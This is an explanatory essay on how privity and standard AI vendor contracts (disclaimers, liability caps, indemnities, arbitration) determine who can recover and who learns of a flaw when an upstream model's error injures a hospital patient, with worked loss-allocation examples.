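# Privity and contract chains in AI: who can seek a remedy and who learns of a flaw when an upstream model fails

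## How an AI product is built on other companies' models, and what privity means

Most companies that sell an AI product did not train the model inside it. Few firms have the data, computing power and specialist staff to train a large general model, so the rest rent or download one and build on it. techUK, the British technology trade association, held a workshop on AI procurement in March 2026 and calls buying AI from third parties "far more common" than building it in-house. This creates a supply chain that starts with the company that trained the model and ends with a person affected by its output. Each organisation in the chain has a contract with the next.

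Under a rule that lawyers call privity, a contract generally gives rights to, and puts duties on, only the people who made it. When a flaw in a model hurts someone at the end of a chain of contracts, privity largely determines whom that person can sue and how the companies in between can pass the loss back. The chain also affects who hears about the flaw.

### From the model provider to the patient

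Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to triage patients, which means sorting them on arrival by how urgently they need care. The hospital bought the assistant from a software company, which licenses the model inside it from a firm that specialises in medical language. That firm made its model by taking a general model, called the base model, from a large AI laboratory and training it further on medical text. The base model understates the urgency of some symptoms. The further training does not correct this fault, the software company's tests miss it, and the assistant puts a patient with those symptoms near the back of the queue. The patient waits and suffers lasting harm.

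| Party | What it does | In the triage case | Has a contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains a general model and offers it through an interface or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the model) | The AI laboratory | The fine-tuner |
| Fine-tuner | Trains another company's model further for a narrower purpose | The medical language firm | The model provider and the integrator |
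| Integrator | Builds a product around a model it did not train | The software company | The fine-tuner and the hospital |
| Deployer | Uses the finished product in its work | The hospital | The integrator, and sometimes the patient |
| Affected person | Uses the product or is subject to its output | The patient | The hospital, at most |

Upstream means towards the laboratory, downstream towards the patient.

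Real chains are more complicated. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, identify six roles, including suppliers of data and computing infrastructure, and one company may fill several. Developers also commonly add other firms' models for secondary features. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, gives the example of a hospital tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer. Its developer buys a voice recognition model from another firm so that doctors can dictate comments into the report. The buyer of a product may know little about whose models it contains. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, mention exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition.

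Each contract in the chain joins only two neighbours. The model provider has made promises to the fine-tuner, the fine-tuner to the integrator, and the integrator to the hospital. The provider has promised the hospital nothing and may never have heard of it. According to Cobbe and colleagues, companies that sell AI as a service use standard-form contracts, at least with smaller clients, and make few if any checks on who their customers are or what they intend to do. An American patient has probably signed an agreement with the hospital, while an NHS patient usually has no contract with anyone.

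### *Winterbottom v. Wright*

The best-known case applying privity to an injured person involved a mail coach. In August 1840, a coach travelling from Hartford to Holyhead gave way and threw its driver, Winterbottom, from his seat, laming him for life. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster General to supply the coach and keep it safe. Nathaniel Atkinson and his partners had contracted with the Postmaster General to provide horses and coachmen, and to use only the official coach. Winterbottom had contracted to work for Atkinson, but he had no contract with Wright, who was responsible for the coach's safety.

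He sued Wright in the Court of Exchequer and lost (*Winterbottom v. Wright*, 1842). The judges heard no evidence about the coach, because Wright's counsel, Byles, argued that the claim failed even if every fact in it was true, and all four judges agreed. Byles worried that such claims would have no limit. If a plaintiff could "run through the length of three contracts", he argued, he could run through any number of them. If a ship's cable broke, everyone who suffered might sue the cable's manufacturer and perhaps every seller of the iron. Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, foresaw "absurd and outrageous consequences". Baron Alderson thought that once the law went one step past the contracting parties, "there is no reason why we should not go fifty".

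Abinger also gave a reason that gets less attention. Wright and the Postmaster General might already have settled their accounts, and the driver's lawsuit would reopen that settlement. Baron Rolfe's reason was narrower and probably the most durable of them all. He reasoned that Wright's duty to keep the coach safe came solely from his contract, so he owed it to the Postmaster General and not to the driver.

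None of the judges denied that this was hard on Winterbottom, but Alderson said he could have made himself a party to the contract. That was unrealistic for a coachman in 1840, and it is even less realistic for an emergency department patient who doesn't know that a model provider exists.

The triage chain closely matches the case, with the model provider in Wright's place. Three commercial contracts link the provider to the hospital, and the patient is party to none of them. Abinger's point about settled accounts also applies fairly well, because a provider sets its prices based on the liability it has agreed with its own customers, and a patient's claim would bypass that agreement. The fear of endless claims is harder to judge. One model serves vastly more people than one coach, so many more people could bring claims, but that is also a reason to want the provider to take care.

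Ninety years later, in *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, Lord Atkin stressed that the Exchequer had ruled on the written pleadings alone, which makes the exact point of law easy to identify. The driver had relied on a duty that came from a contract. Negligence, where the law itself imposes the duty, has since become a separate way to sue without privity, though it has its own obstacles.

### When an outsider can enforce a contract

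Contract law itself also has exceptions to privity. Under the old English rule, even a person whom a contract was meant to help could not enforce it, as the Lord Chancellor's Department's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* record. The *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* changed that for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. An outsider may now enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. An outsider may also enforce a term that purports to confer a benefit on them, unless it appears from the contract that the parties did not intend them to have that right. Either way, the contract must expressly identify the outsider by name, class or description.

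Suppose the integrator promises the hospital that the assistant will flag certain symptoms as urgent, for the safety of the hospital's patients. The contract then identifies patients as a class, and an injured patient could argue that the promise was made for their benefit. That argument is reasonable, but the hospital and the integrator can defeat it in advance by adding a sentence to the contract that rules out third-party rights. The patient has a weaker argument further upstream, because a licence between the fine-tuner and the integrator may cover accuracy, uptime and price without mentioning patients.

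A third party who can enforce a contract under the 1999 Act is subject to any limit on liability in it and any clause sending disputes to arbitration. A contracting party can challenge a clause excluding liability for negligence as unreasonable under section 2(2) of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, but a third party relying on the 1999 Act cannot, except for death or personal injury. That exception would protect an injured patient, but not a hospital trying to recover its own financial losses by enforcing a promise between two companies upstream.

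The Act can also help the upstream companies, because it lets someone outside a contract rely on a clause that limits liability. If the hospital agrees to a limit that expressly covers the integrator's suppliers, the model provider can rely on that limit against the hospital even though it didn't sign the contract. It can't use the limit against the patient, who didn't agree to it.

In American contract law, the third-party beneficiary doctrine allows some outsiders to enforce a contract, though the rules vary by state. California's leading modern case closely resembles the patient's position. Sharmalee Goonewardene worked for a travel company, Altour, which had hired the payroll firm ADP to calculate its staff's wages. She alleged years of unpaid overtime and sued both companies. An appeal court let her contract claim against ADP go ahead, reasoning that Altour had hired ADP to carry out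 Altour's own legal duties to its employees.

The state's Supreme Court reversed. In *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2019) required someone outside a contract to show that she was likely to benefit from it, that a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit her, and that letting her sue was consistent with the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Goonewardene did not meet the second and third requirements. An employer ordinarily hires a payroll firm for its own benefit, even if its employees also gain. And if every employee could add the payroll firm to a wage claim, the firm would pass its legal costs on to the employer through higher fees.

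A patient could perhaps distinguish the case, because the point of triage is to get sick people seen in the right order, so the benefit to patients looks more like a purpose than a side effect. But the hospital may equally have bought the software to shorten queues and reduce its wage bill, and the argument about legal costs applies almost unchanged to a software supplier. An older decision, *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), further weakens the claim for patients of public hospitals. The Supreme Court of California rejected claims by people who stood to gain from companies' contracts with the government, calling them "only incidental beneficiaries" and noting that the contracts nowhere made the companies liable to them. On these authorities, the patient would probably lose against the integrator, and the claim against the model provider, two contracts further up, looks close to hopeless.

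So the loss normally passes back along the chain one contract at a time. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the July 2026 legal statement of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that sets out how English law applies to new technology. The Taskforce says an NHS trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer of a defective tool. After paying the patient, the hospital claims against the integrator, the integrator against the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner against the model provider. The Taskforce expects contract to be the main basis for allocating liability between companies in an AI supply chain. Its earlier draft suggested that cases needing a negligence analysis may be rare in practice, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*.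 The statement does not bind the courts, as Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* pointed out about the draft.

Each of those claims depends on the wording of a different contract. If the integrator promised the hospital more than the fine-tuner promised the integrator, the integrator has to cover the difference itself.

### How a flaw gets in, and how far it spreads

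An upstream flaw is a defect in a model, or in how its provider serves it, that appears in products further down the chain. How the flaw arose affects who could have caught it and what evidence survives.

In the triage case, the flaw dates from training. The base model may have learned from text that played the symptoms down, and it has behaved this way since release. Because a training flaw is stable, anyone who tests the same version of the model with the right symptoms can find it, either before buying or years later when preparing for a trial. However, it is hard to know which symptoms to try.

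In another version of the story, the hospital tests the assistant on these same symptoms in spring, and it ranks them correctly. In summer the provider releases a new version of the base model that is better at most things but worse at this one, and the fine-tuner switches to it. This is an update flaw, and it makes the hospital's tests out of date even though nobody at the hospital changed anything. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers regularly update their models and that customers may lack the visibility or capacity to reassess them. Once the old version is no longer available, it is hard even to show that something changed.

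Or the model stays exactly as it was and the machinery that runs it goes wrong. A server might cut off the end of a long list of symptoms, or a bad software change might garble a small share of the calculations. A serving flaw of this sort can come and go within hours and affect only some requests, so that an investigator who repeats the question next morning gets the right answer. The logs may then be the only evidence, and the provider is likely to hold many of them. (A fine-tuner that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines is in a different position: it gets no update it did not install, and faults in serving are its own.)

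Many products run on the same model, so one flaw can reach many of them at once. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition service that performs poorly on particular demographic groups and passes that bias on to every application that relies on it. Such a flaw is hard for any one customer to spot. Suppose 2,000 hospitals use products built on the same base model, each hospital triages 100 patients a day, and the flaw causes one serious error in every 5,000 cases. A single hospital then sees an error about once every 50 days and could put it down to bad luck or a tired nurse. There are 40 errors a day across all the hospitals, but only someone who can combine their cases will see a pattern.

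A fault in an upstream model doesn't affect every product built on it in the same way. A fine-tuner's extra training may correct the fault, an integrator may have a fixed rule that overrides the model, and a good nurse may ignore the faulty output. This makes diagnosis harder, because one hospital may report trouble while a neighbour using a different product sees none. A suspect model is also difficult to remove. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that let other industries isolate a failure, and that an application designed around one model's quirks can be hard to move to another.

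### The accountability horizon

Even if the hospital comes to suspect the assistant, it may not be able to identify every company in the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which an organisation cannot see the chain its accountability horizon. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but it may know nothing past one or two steps. The hospital knows the integrator and may have heard of the fine-tuner, but it could easily not know the name of the base model.

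Their definition of the horizon is based on dealings and data flows rather than contracts, so it differs from privity. The two tend to have nearly the same limits, because a contract is the usual way to get a name, a contact and some right to ask questions. But a hospital may know whose model it is using and still have no contractual claim against that company.

Model providers, at the top of the chain, often don't know where their models end up, and the organisations that deploy them rarely have access to the model or to details of its training and testing. A proper risk assessment requires knowledge of both the model and its use, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no single party has enough of both. They conclude that regulating these chains through risk management is arguably inappropriate. That seems too strong for training flaws, since an integrator with a good set of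 test cases can learn a lot about a model without knowing how it was trained. The conclusion is much more persuasive for updates and serving faults, which a test before launch cannot catch. The remedies they discuss, such as checking customers' identities and monitoring how they use a service, would let providers see only a step or two further along the chain.

### Remedy and information

The patient's case raises two questions that are easy to confuse: who can get a remedy, and who learns of the failure? Hopkins and colleagues sort responses to harm into recourse, which halts it; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention. Whether the patient gets compensation is largely a matter of law. Repairing the model or preventing the next injury depends on whether someone who can change the model learns of the failure.

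Compensating the injured patient and fixing the model can each happen without the other. The hospital's insurer might pay the patient in full under a confidential settlement, while the model provider hears nothing about it and the other 1,999 hospitals keep using the same model. Or the provider might find the flaw in its own tests and correct it in the next version without announcing it. Future patients would then be safer, but the injured patient would never learn that they had grounds to sue.

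Who can seek a remedy and who learns of a flaw are separate questions, but they affect each other. To recover money from the fine-tuner, the integrator has to explain what went wrong, so a contract term that blocks the claim also removes one reason to report the flaw. A good claim can also fail for lack of information. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a review of Cobbe, Veale and Singh's paper warns that it may be impossible to identify which company, or combination of companies, caused a given output. Brown argues that organisations deploying AI need a way to pass problems back up to the supplier best placed to fix them, but the law of privity doesn't require anyone to provide one.

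## What the contracts say about who pays when a model fails

The cost of compensating the patient passes back from company to company only as far as each contract allows. The model provider's contracts, at the top of the chain, are mostly similar standard forms published online. The provider promises very little about how well its model works and usually limits what it will pay to a year's fees or less. It may offer to cover a customer against copyright claims, but not against a claim by a patient hurt by a wrong answer.

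### The standard terms

Businesses that build on a model usually reach it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI sells this access under its Services Agreement. A new version replaced the May 2025 text on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives online terms. ConductAtlas' automated summary of the new version still lists the liability cap, the exclusion of consequential loss, the intellectual property indemnity and the arbitration clause.

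Anthropic's counterpart is its *Commercial Terms of Service*. Two documents govern Google's Gemini API: the general terms for all Google APIs, last changed in November 2021 (Google, 2021), and the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2026). The additional terms took effect on 23 March and were still current in October, according to ConductAtlas. A company that downloads a model's weights often gets them under the Apache License 2.0, a general open-source licence that OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

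| | OpenAI (May 2025 text) | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation | None | None | None |
| Most the provider will pay | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 6 months' payments, or supplying the API again | Nothing |
| Exceptions to that limit | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | None listed | Whatever the law requires |
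| Provider covers the customer against | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Nothing | Nothing |
| Customer covers the provider against | Claims about its application, its inputs or the outputs, and breaches of the agreement | Claims about its inputs, and prohibited uses | Misuse, breaches of the terms, and data it puts through the API | Claims arising from extra promises it makes to others |
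| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin | Courts in Santa Clara County | No clause |

These terms are starting points for negotiation. OpenAI's order forms take precedence over its standard agreement, so a customer with bargaining power can get a higher liability cap or a firmer promise, though a small fine-tuner probably can't.

### What the provider promises about the model

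All of these providers supply their models "as is". This warranty disclaimer means that the seller promises nothing about quality and excludes promises the law would otherwise add to the contract, such as fitness for the buyer's purpose. Anthropic adds that it does not warrant outputs to be "accurate, complete or error-free".

OpenAI does make one real promise, that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". To rely on it, the fine-tuner in the triage case would need to find a statement in OpenAI's published material that proved untrue of the model. A claim that the model is strong on medical questions might be enough. OpenAI would answer that no such claim covers every symptom, and that the company expressly declined to guarantee "that defects will be corrected".

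OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which prevail over the main agreement if the two conflict, state that its services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health ...". Yet the same document sets terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare and warns that product's users against relying "primarily or solely" on the output when making decisions about a patient. A hospital could reasonably question what the product is intended for. OpenAI could argue that it sells an aid to clinicians, who still make the decisions, but a triage assistant is useful mainly because busy staff act on its ranking.

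Google's terms are stricter. They bar developers from using the Gemini API "in clinical practice" or to provide medical advice, and Google's general API terms prohibit any activity in which a failure could lead to death or personal injury. A fine-tuner that built the triage model on this API would have broken its contract before the model was used on any patient. Google Cloud, which sells access to the same family of models under different terms, also bans high-risk activities, and ConductAtlas recorded in October 2026 that Google had extended that ban to AI agents.

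Integrators further down the chain pass the disclaimer on. IPsoft, which sells businesses a cloud service with AI features, describes outputs as "not tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed" to be accurate, and also makes its customers accept third-party providers' terms. Anthropic requires its customers to warn users that factual statements in outputs may be false. Lawyers call a term like this, which makes one party impose a duty or warning on the next, a flow-down clause. When the triage assistant reaches the hospital, three companies may each have declined to guarantee the accuracy of the same ranking.

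### Excluded losses and caps

A customer who proves that the provider broke a promise still cannot recover every kind of loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refuse to pay for indirect or consequential loss, which broadly means knock-on losses such as the customer's lost profits. Such clauses are standard. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts them on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks. The count is automated and should be treated with some caution, but the platforms include Tinder and a site for online courses, which suggests that AI companies adopted the clause from other internet companies.

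When a model fails and the fine-tuner has to pay the integrator, what the fine-tuner can recover from the provider depends largely on whether a court classifies that payment as a direct or a consequential loss. If it is consequential, the fine-tuner recovers nothing, and the cap doesn't matter. English courts have traditionally read consequential loss narrowly, as loss from special circumstances that both parties knew about. On that reading, an ordinary liability to a customer is still recoverable. Google's API terms leave less room for this argument because they also exclude "financial losses", which seems to cover money owed to the integrator.

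Any damages the exclusion doesn't bar are still subject to a cap. Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months, and applies the limit to negligence and "strict product liability" as well as breach of contract. OpenAI uses the same period, and Microsoft's standard customer agreement has tied its cap on subscriptions to twelve months' payments. Google's period is six months, and Google may choose to supply the API again instead of paying. A cap based on past fees is especially harsh on new customers. If the patient's injury happens in the fine-tuner's second month, the cap may be about one month's fees.

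OpenAI and Anthropic cap both sides' liability, but the caps mostly protect the provider, because a provider rarely suffers a large loss when a customer's software gives a patient bad advice. Google caps only its own liability and that of its suppliers and distributors.

The exceptions to the liability caps matter most when a provider already knew about the flaw. OpenAI lifts its cap for "gross negligence or willful misconduct". A fine-tuner could argue that releasing a model known to understate dangerous symptoms qualifies. But it would need evidence of what OpenAI knew, and OpenAI would hold most of that evidence. Anthropic's only listed exception is for indemnities, so its customer would have to rely on any limits the law places on the cap.

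Surveys suggest that liability caps are close to universal. In 2025 TermScout, a company that rates contracts, worked with Stanford's CodeX centre on a review of AI vendors' terms. The review reported that 88% of the contracts capped the vendor's liability and 17% contained a compliance warranty. The 88% figure doesn't show how high the caps are, and the hospital could recover far less under a cap of one month's fees than under a cap of ten years' fees.

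### Indemnities in both directions

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs from particular claims. AI companies advertise theirs prominently. Google Cloud tells business customers that it will cover claims "like copyright infringement", whether they stem from the training data or the output. Microsoft announced a similar commitment for its Copilot products in September 2023, provided customers used the built-in filters. Anthropic and OpenAI also defend customers against claims that the companies' services infringe intellectual property.

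None of these indemnities covers a wrong or harmful answer. The provider may defend the hospital if a novelist sues because the assistant reproduced a chapter of her book, but it won't if a patient sues because the assistant put him at the back of the queue. This is probably because copyright risk comes largely from training data, which the provider chose and which is the same for every customer, whereas the harm from a wrong answer depends on how the customer uses it. The distinction is sensible up to a point, but it works less well for a flaw in the base model, which is also the same for every customer.

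Even the copyright indemnities are narrower than the advertising suggests. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity for outputs if the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products, as integrators often do. Google Cloud lists the services that qualify, and a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* restricts cover to paid use. Neither of the two documents that govern the Gemini API gives developers an indemnity from Google. A provider's indemnity protects the integrator but not the hospital, unless the integrator makes the hospital a similar promise. IPsoft's AI terms exclude infringing output from the claims it covers.

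Customers also indemnify providers, sometimes for much more. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against any third-party claim related to the customer's applications or to "Customer Content", which OpenAI defines to include both the model's inputs and its outputs. A wrong answer from the model therefore counts as the customer's content, and if a patient sued OpenAI over that answer, the customer would have to cover the claim, at least on the agreement's wording.

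*Private Ordering and Generative AI*, by Lilian Edwards and colleagues, identified this pattern early. The study mapped the terms of a sample of generative AI providers, and of some companies deploying their models, between January and March 2023. It concluded that providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, as search engines and social networks do, even though a generative model produces content instead of hosting other people's. Calling an output "Customer Content" fits that description very well. The study was a pilot and concentrated on copyright and data protection, so it is limited evidence about liability for harm.

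The caps widen the imbalance because OpenAI exempts indemnities from its cap. In the triage case, the fine-tuner could recover at most a year's fees for a flawed model, while OpenAI could in principle recover all of a patient's damages from the fine-tuner. OpenAI might not succeed, because English and Californian courts have traditionally wanted clear wording before letting a company pass on the cost of its own negligence. A small fine-tuner might also go bankrupt.

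Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to a customer's inputs or to prohibited uses but not everything the customer's application does. A patient's symptoms are an input, though, so the parties could dispute what "related to" means. A triage product built on the Gemini API would breach Google's ban on clinical use, and a business customer must indemnify Google for claims arising from breaches.

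The Apache licence has a similar effect, although it involves no fees. It excludes the licensor's liability for all kinds of damages, as far as the law allows. A fine-tuner may offer a warranty to its own customers, but only on its own behalf, and it must protect the original developers from any resulting claims.

### A separate arbitration at each link

Anthropic sends contract disputes to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK and in San Francisco for everyone else. OpenAI also requires arbitration, after a 60-day period for informal talks. Google sends disputes over its APIs to the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

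Arbitration suits a chain of contracts badly because disputes over the same failure can end up in different places. The patient can sue the hospital in open court, because the patient never agreed to the provider's terms. The hospital and the integrator may then fight in another court, while the fine-tuner and the provider go to arbitration. OpenAI's agreement bars combining an arbitration with others, except for batches of similar claims by 25 or more claimants. Two companies arguing over an invoice may still both prefer arbitration, which can be quicker and cheaper than a trial.

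So the fine-tuner can lose twice. One tribunal may find that the base model was at fault and make the fine-tuner pay the integrator. The next may hear different evidence, decide that the additional medical training caused the error, and reject the fine-tuner's claim against the provider. Neither finding need bind the other tribunal. Under OpenAI's terms, the party that starts the arbitration also pays all the filing fees, so a fine-tuner whose claim is worth at most $24,000 may reasonably decide not to bring it. The provider then pays nothing, even if its disclaimer would have failed.

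### Clauses that protect companies upstream

Some contracts give rights to companies that never signed them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for people who use its Claude assistant directly, are a contract with Anthropic "and not our Providers", a term it defines as its affiliates, licensors, distributors and service providers. The user therefore cannot hold a Provider to any promise in the contract. But the Providers are "intended third party beneficiaries" of the disclaimers and the liability cap, so a Provider can rely on those clauses if the user sues it.

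OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) protect its affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors in the same way. Anthropic caps its liability to a consumer at $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater, and OpenAI at $100 or twelve months' payments. According to ConductAtlas, Google's cap is $200 or twelve months' fees, with no limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Google Terms of Service* (2026) also records that Google replaced a promise to use "reasonable skill and care" with an "as is" disclaimer in June 2026.

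None of this affects the patient in the original triage case, who accepted no terms. But the integrator might also sell a symptom checker for home use and copy Anthropic's clause into its terms, which users accept with one tap. If the flawed model then outputs that a user's chest pain can wait, the model provider, two contracts up the chain, may be able to invoke a $100 cap against that user.

This kind of clause is much older than AI. Shipping lawyers call it a Himalaya clause, after a cruise ship whose passenger fell from a gangway. Her ticket protected the shipping line from claims, so she sued the ship's master and boatswain instead. In *Adler v. Dickson* (1954), the Court of Appeal in England let her, because the ticket did not protect them. Carriers responded by extending the contract's protection to their crews and contractors. They had a legitimate commercial reason, since without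 such a clause a claimant can get round an agreed limit by suing someone who was not party to the agreement. Companies that negotiate a shipping contract usually know the limit and can insure against losses above it, but the user of a symptom checker has not negotiated any terms and is unlikely to have such insurance.

End users get no matching right. OpenAI's business agreement states that there are "no intended third-party beneficiaries" and that nothing in it gives any outsider a right to sue. That wording would probably defeat a patient's claim under California's *Goonewardene* test. Anthropic's commercial terms do not mention outsiders' rights, but they contain no promise about accuracy for an outsider to enforce.

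Google's API terms limit the liability of its suppliers and distributors but also disclaim any third-party beneficiary rights, so a supplier that tried to rely on the limit might be unable to enforce it. OpenAI's business agreement has the same conflict over its licensors.

### Where the law overrides a clause

Consumers in Europe can escape many of these terms. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes limits on a seller's liability for death or personal injury, and clauses that hinder a consumer from going to court. A $100 cap on an injury claim would probably fail. OpenAI has separate terms for consumers in the European Economic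 Area, Switzerland and the UK, and its general terms, like Anthropic's, concede that some limits may not apply everywhere. (A separate EU rule prevents companies from contracting out of product liability to an injured person.)

The directive does not protect the hospital or the companies above it, because they are not consumers. English law protects businesses to some extent. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A regional version of one Google Cloud contract accordingly leaves that liability unlimited, while capping most others at $10,000. But the rule exists to protect the victim, and in *Thompson v. T. Lohan* (1987) the Court of Appeal held that it did not stop two companies from agreeing which of them would ultimately pay a victim's compensation. If the patient has already been paid, the hospital's claim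 against the integrator looks much like a dispute over that kind of agreement.

Other English business terms may have to pass a test of reasonableness, but the contract's choice of law can prevent that test from applying. Anthropic and OpenAI put their British customers' contracts under Irish law. For American customers, both use California law, under which a company cannot enforce a clause that excuses it from its own fraud or wilful injury. That rule would cover deliberate wrongdoing but leave the cap in place for most honest mistakes. The caps will therefore usually be enforceable between businesses.

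### How a $900,000 loss divides

Suppose the hospital pays the injured patient $900,000 and then tries to recover it. The integrator's contract caps its liability to the hospital at $150,000. The fine-tuner's cap is $60,000, and the model provider's is $24,000. Assume for now that every claim succeeds up to the cap.

| Party | Pays | Recovers from the next company up | Bears | Share of the loss |
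|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $900,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 | 83.3% |
| Integrator | $150,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuner | $60,000 | $24,000 | $36,000 | 4.0% |
| Model provider | $24,000 | Nothing | $24,000 | 2.7% |

If the provider's disclaimer holds, or if the fine-tuner downloaded the weights under the Apache licence, the provider pays nothing and the fine-tuner bears $60,000. If the integrator's disclaimer holds, the hospital bears the full $900,000 and no claim passes up the chain.

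The caps shrink on the way up because they follow the fees, and each company normally charges more than it pays for the model underneath. The amount that reaches the provider can never exceed the smallest cap along the way. If *L* is the loss and *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the three caps, the provider pays at most:

*m* = min(*L*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃)

The example assumes that each upstream contract serves a single hospital. An integrator with 50 hospitals might pay the fine-tuner 50 times as much, or $3 million a year, and the fine-tuner might pay the provider $1.2 million. A single claim would then fall well below both caps. The hospital would still recover only $150,000, but the integrator and fine-tuner could pass all of it up to the provider, whose share would rise to 16.7%.

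That helps with an isolated failure but not with a flaw that affects every hospital. If all 50 hospitals suffer the same loss in the same year, the fine-tuner's $3 million cap comes to $60,000 per hospital and the provider's $1.2 million cap to $24,000. This assumes that each cap applies to the year's claims as a whole, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's caps appear to. The shares return to those in the table, so the protection is weakest when the provider's model has done the most damage.

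### Would the provider pay for the fix?

Suppose the provider could prevent five such cases a year by spending $2 million to correct the flaw. Society would save $4.5 million in the first year, but the provider would save only $120,000, or five times its $24,000 cap. The provider would need almost 17 years to recover the $2 million through lower liability, and the model will be out of use by then.

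More generally, let *F* be the cost of a fix, *k* the number of cases it prevents, and *p* the chance that a claim gets past the disclaimers and reaches the provider. Liability alone fails to pay for a worthwhile fix whenever:

*k* × *p* × *m* < *F* < *k* × *L*

With the pooled contracts described above, *m* could reach $150,000. Five cases would then cost the provider $750,000, so the fix would still lose money.

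AI companies also want customers, so they spend far more on making models accurate than liability caps of this size would justify. To include that motive, let *b* be the profit that the provider expects to lose in reputation and business from each case. It will then pay for the fix if *F* is less than *k*(*pm* + *b*). In the example, *b* has to exceed $376,000. Losing the fine-tuner as a customer would cost the provider $24,000 a year in revenue, which is far too little, but a front-page story that scared off several large hospital groups could cost it enough.

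For reputation to work, people have to learn which model was responsible, and private settlements and arbitrations get little publicity. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, observe that buyers of AI products struggle to judge quality in advance, such as how often a product will make things up, and that this weakens competition between sellers. Reputation probably works well for faults that users notice every day but much less well for rare errors.

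Defenders of caps also point to price. Anthropic calls the limits "an essential basis of the bargain", which is a reasonable argument, since a company that charges $24,000 a year cannot casually insure a $900,000 risk. If providers had to pay for losses in full, they would charge more, and some customers might prefer to pay less and buy their own insurance. Economists since Ronald Coase have added that if the parties can bargain at low cost, it matters little who the law says must bear a loss, because whoever bears it can pay to have it prevented.

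In the triage case, if 2,000 hospitals use products built on the model, the fix costs $1,000 per hospital. The five cases cost those hospitals an average of $1,875 each in losses they can't recover, so all of them would gain by sharing the cost of the fix. But they would first have to discover the flaw, find one another and approach a company none of them has a contract with, and each would do best by letting the others pay. The chain of contracts makes such a bargain very unlikely.

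The most serious defence of the caps is that the integrator knows the use and controls it. A provider whose model serves bakeries and law firms cannot foresee every way a hospital might rely on it. The integrator can test the symptoms that matter and add a rule that always sends patients with chest pain to a nurse. Suppose finding the flaw and adding the rule costs each integrator $50,000. Ten integrators selling triage tools would then spend $500,000 in total, a quarter of the cost of the provider's fix. With more than 40 integrators, the provider's fix is cheaper, and it also helps products unrelated to triage. The defence is therefore strong when a problem is specific to one use, but weak when many products share the flaw.

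It also leaves out the caps' effect on the integrator. With 40 integrators and five cases a year, each would expect to bear about $11,250 a year and would need more than four years to recover its $50,000, though preventing its share of the harm is worth $112,500 a year to everyone affected combined. The company with the best control over the use therefore also has too little reason to act, and most of the loss stays with the hospital, which can retrain its nurses but can't alter the model.

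Economic models of AI supply chains give some support to the worry about incentives, although they mostly study other policies. Qian and colleagues model one provider that sells fine-tuning and access to two competing firms, whose products depend on both the provider's work and their own. In their model, policies that increase competition on quality always benefit consumers, while raising the provider's profits and lowering those of the downstream firms. Policies that push prices down help only when computing or data preparation is expensive, because lower prices give the downstream firms less reason to invest in quality. Computing subsidies help only when those costs are low. The study does not settle who should pay for accidents, but it shows why financial pressure on downstream firms can make the product worse.

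*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds the technology and a specialist that adapts it, with the two bargaining over the revenue. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no standard, because the general developer can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. Stronger standards, properly placed, can benefit both companies. The model is highly simplified and covers safety standards rather than liability caps, but contracts that leave nearly all of a loss with downstream companies also encourage the provider to rely on those companies' precautions. A $24,000 cap gives the provider little reason to check whether they took any.

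## What customers are not told about the model inside a product

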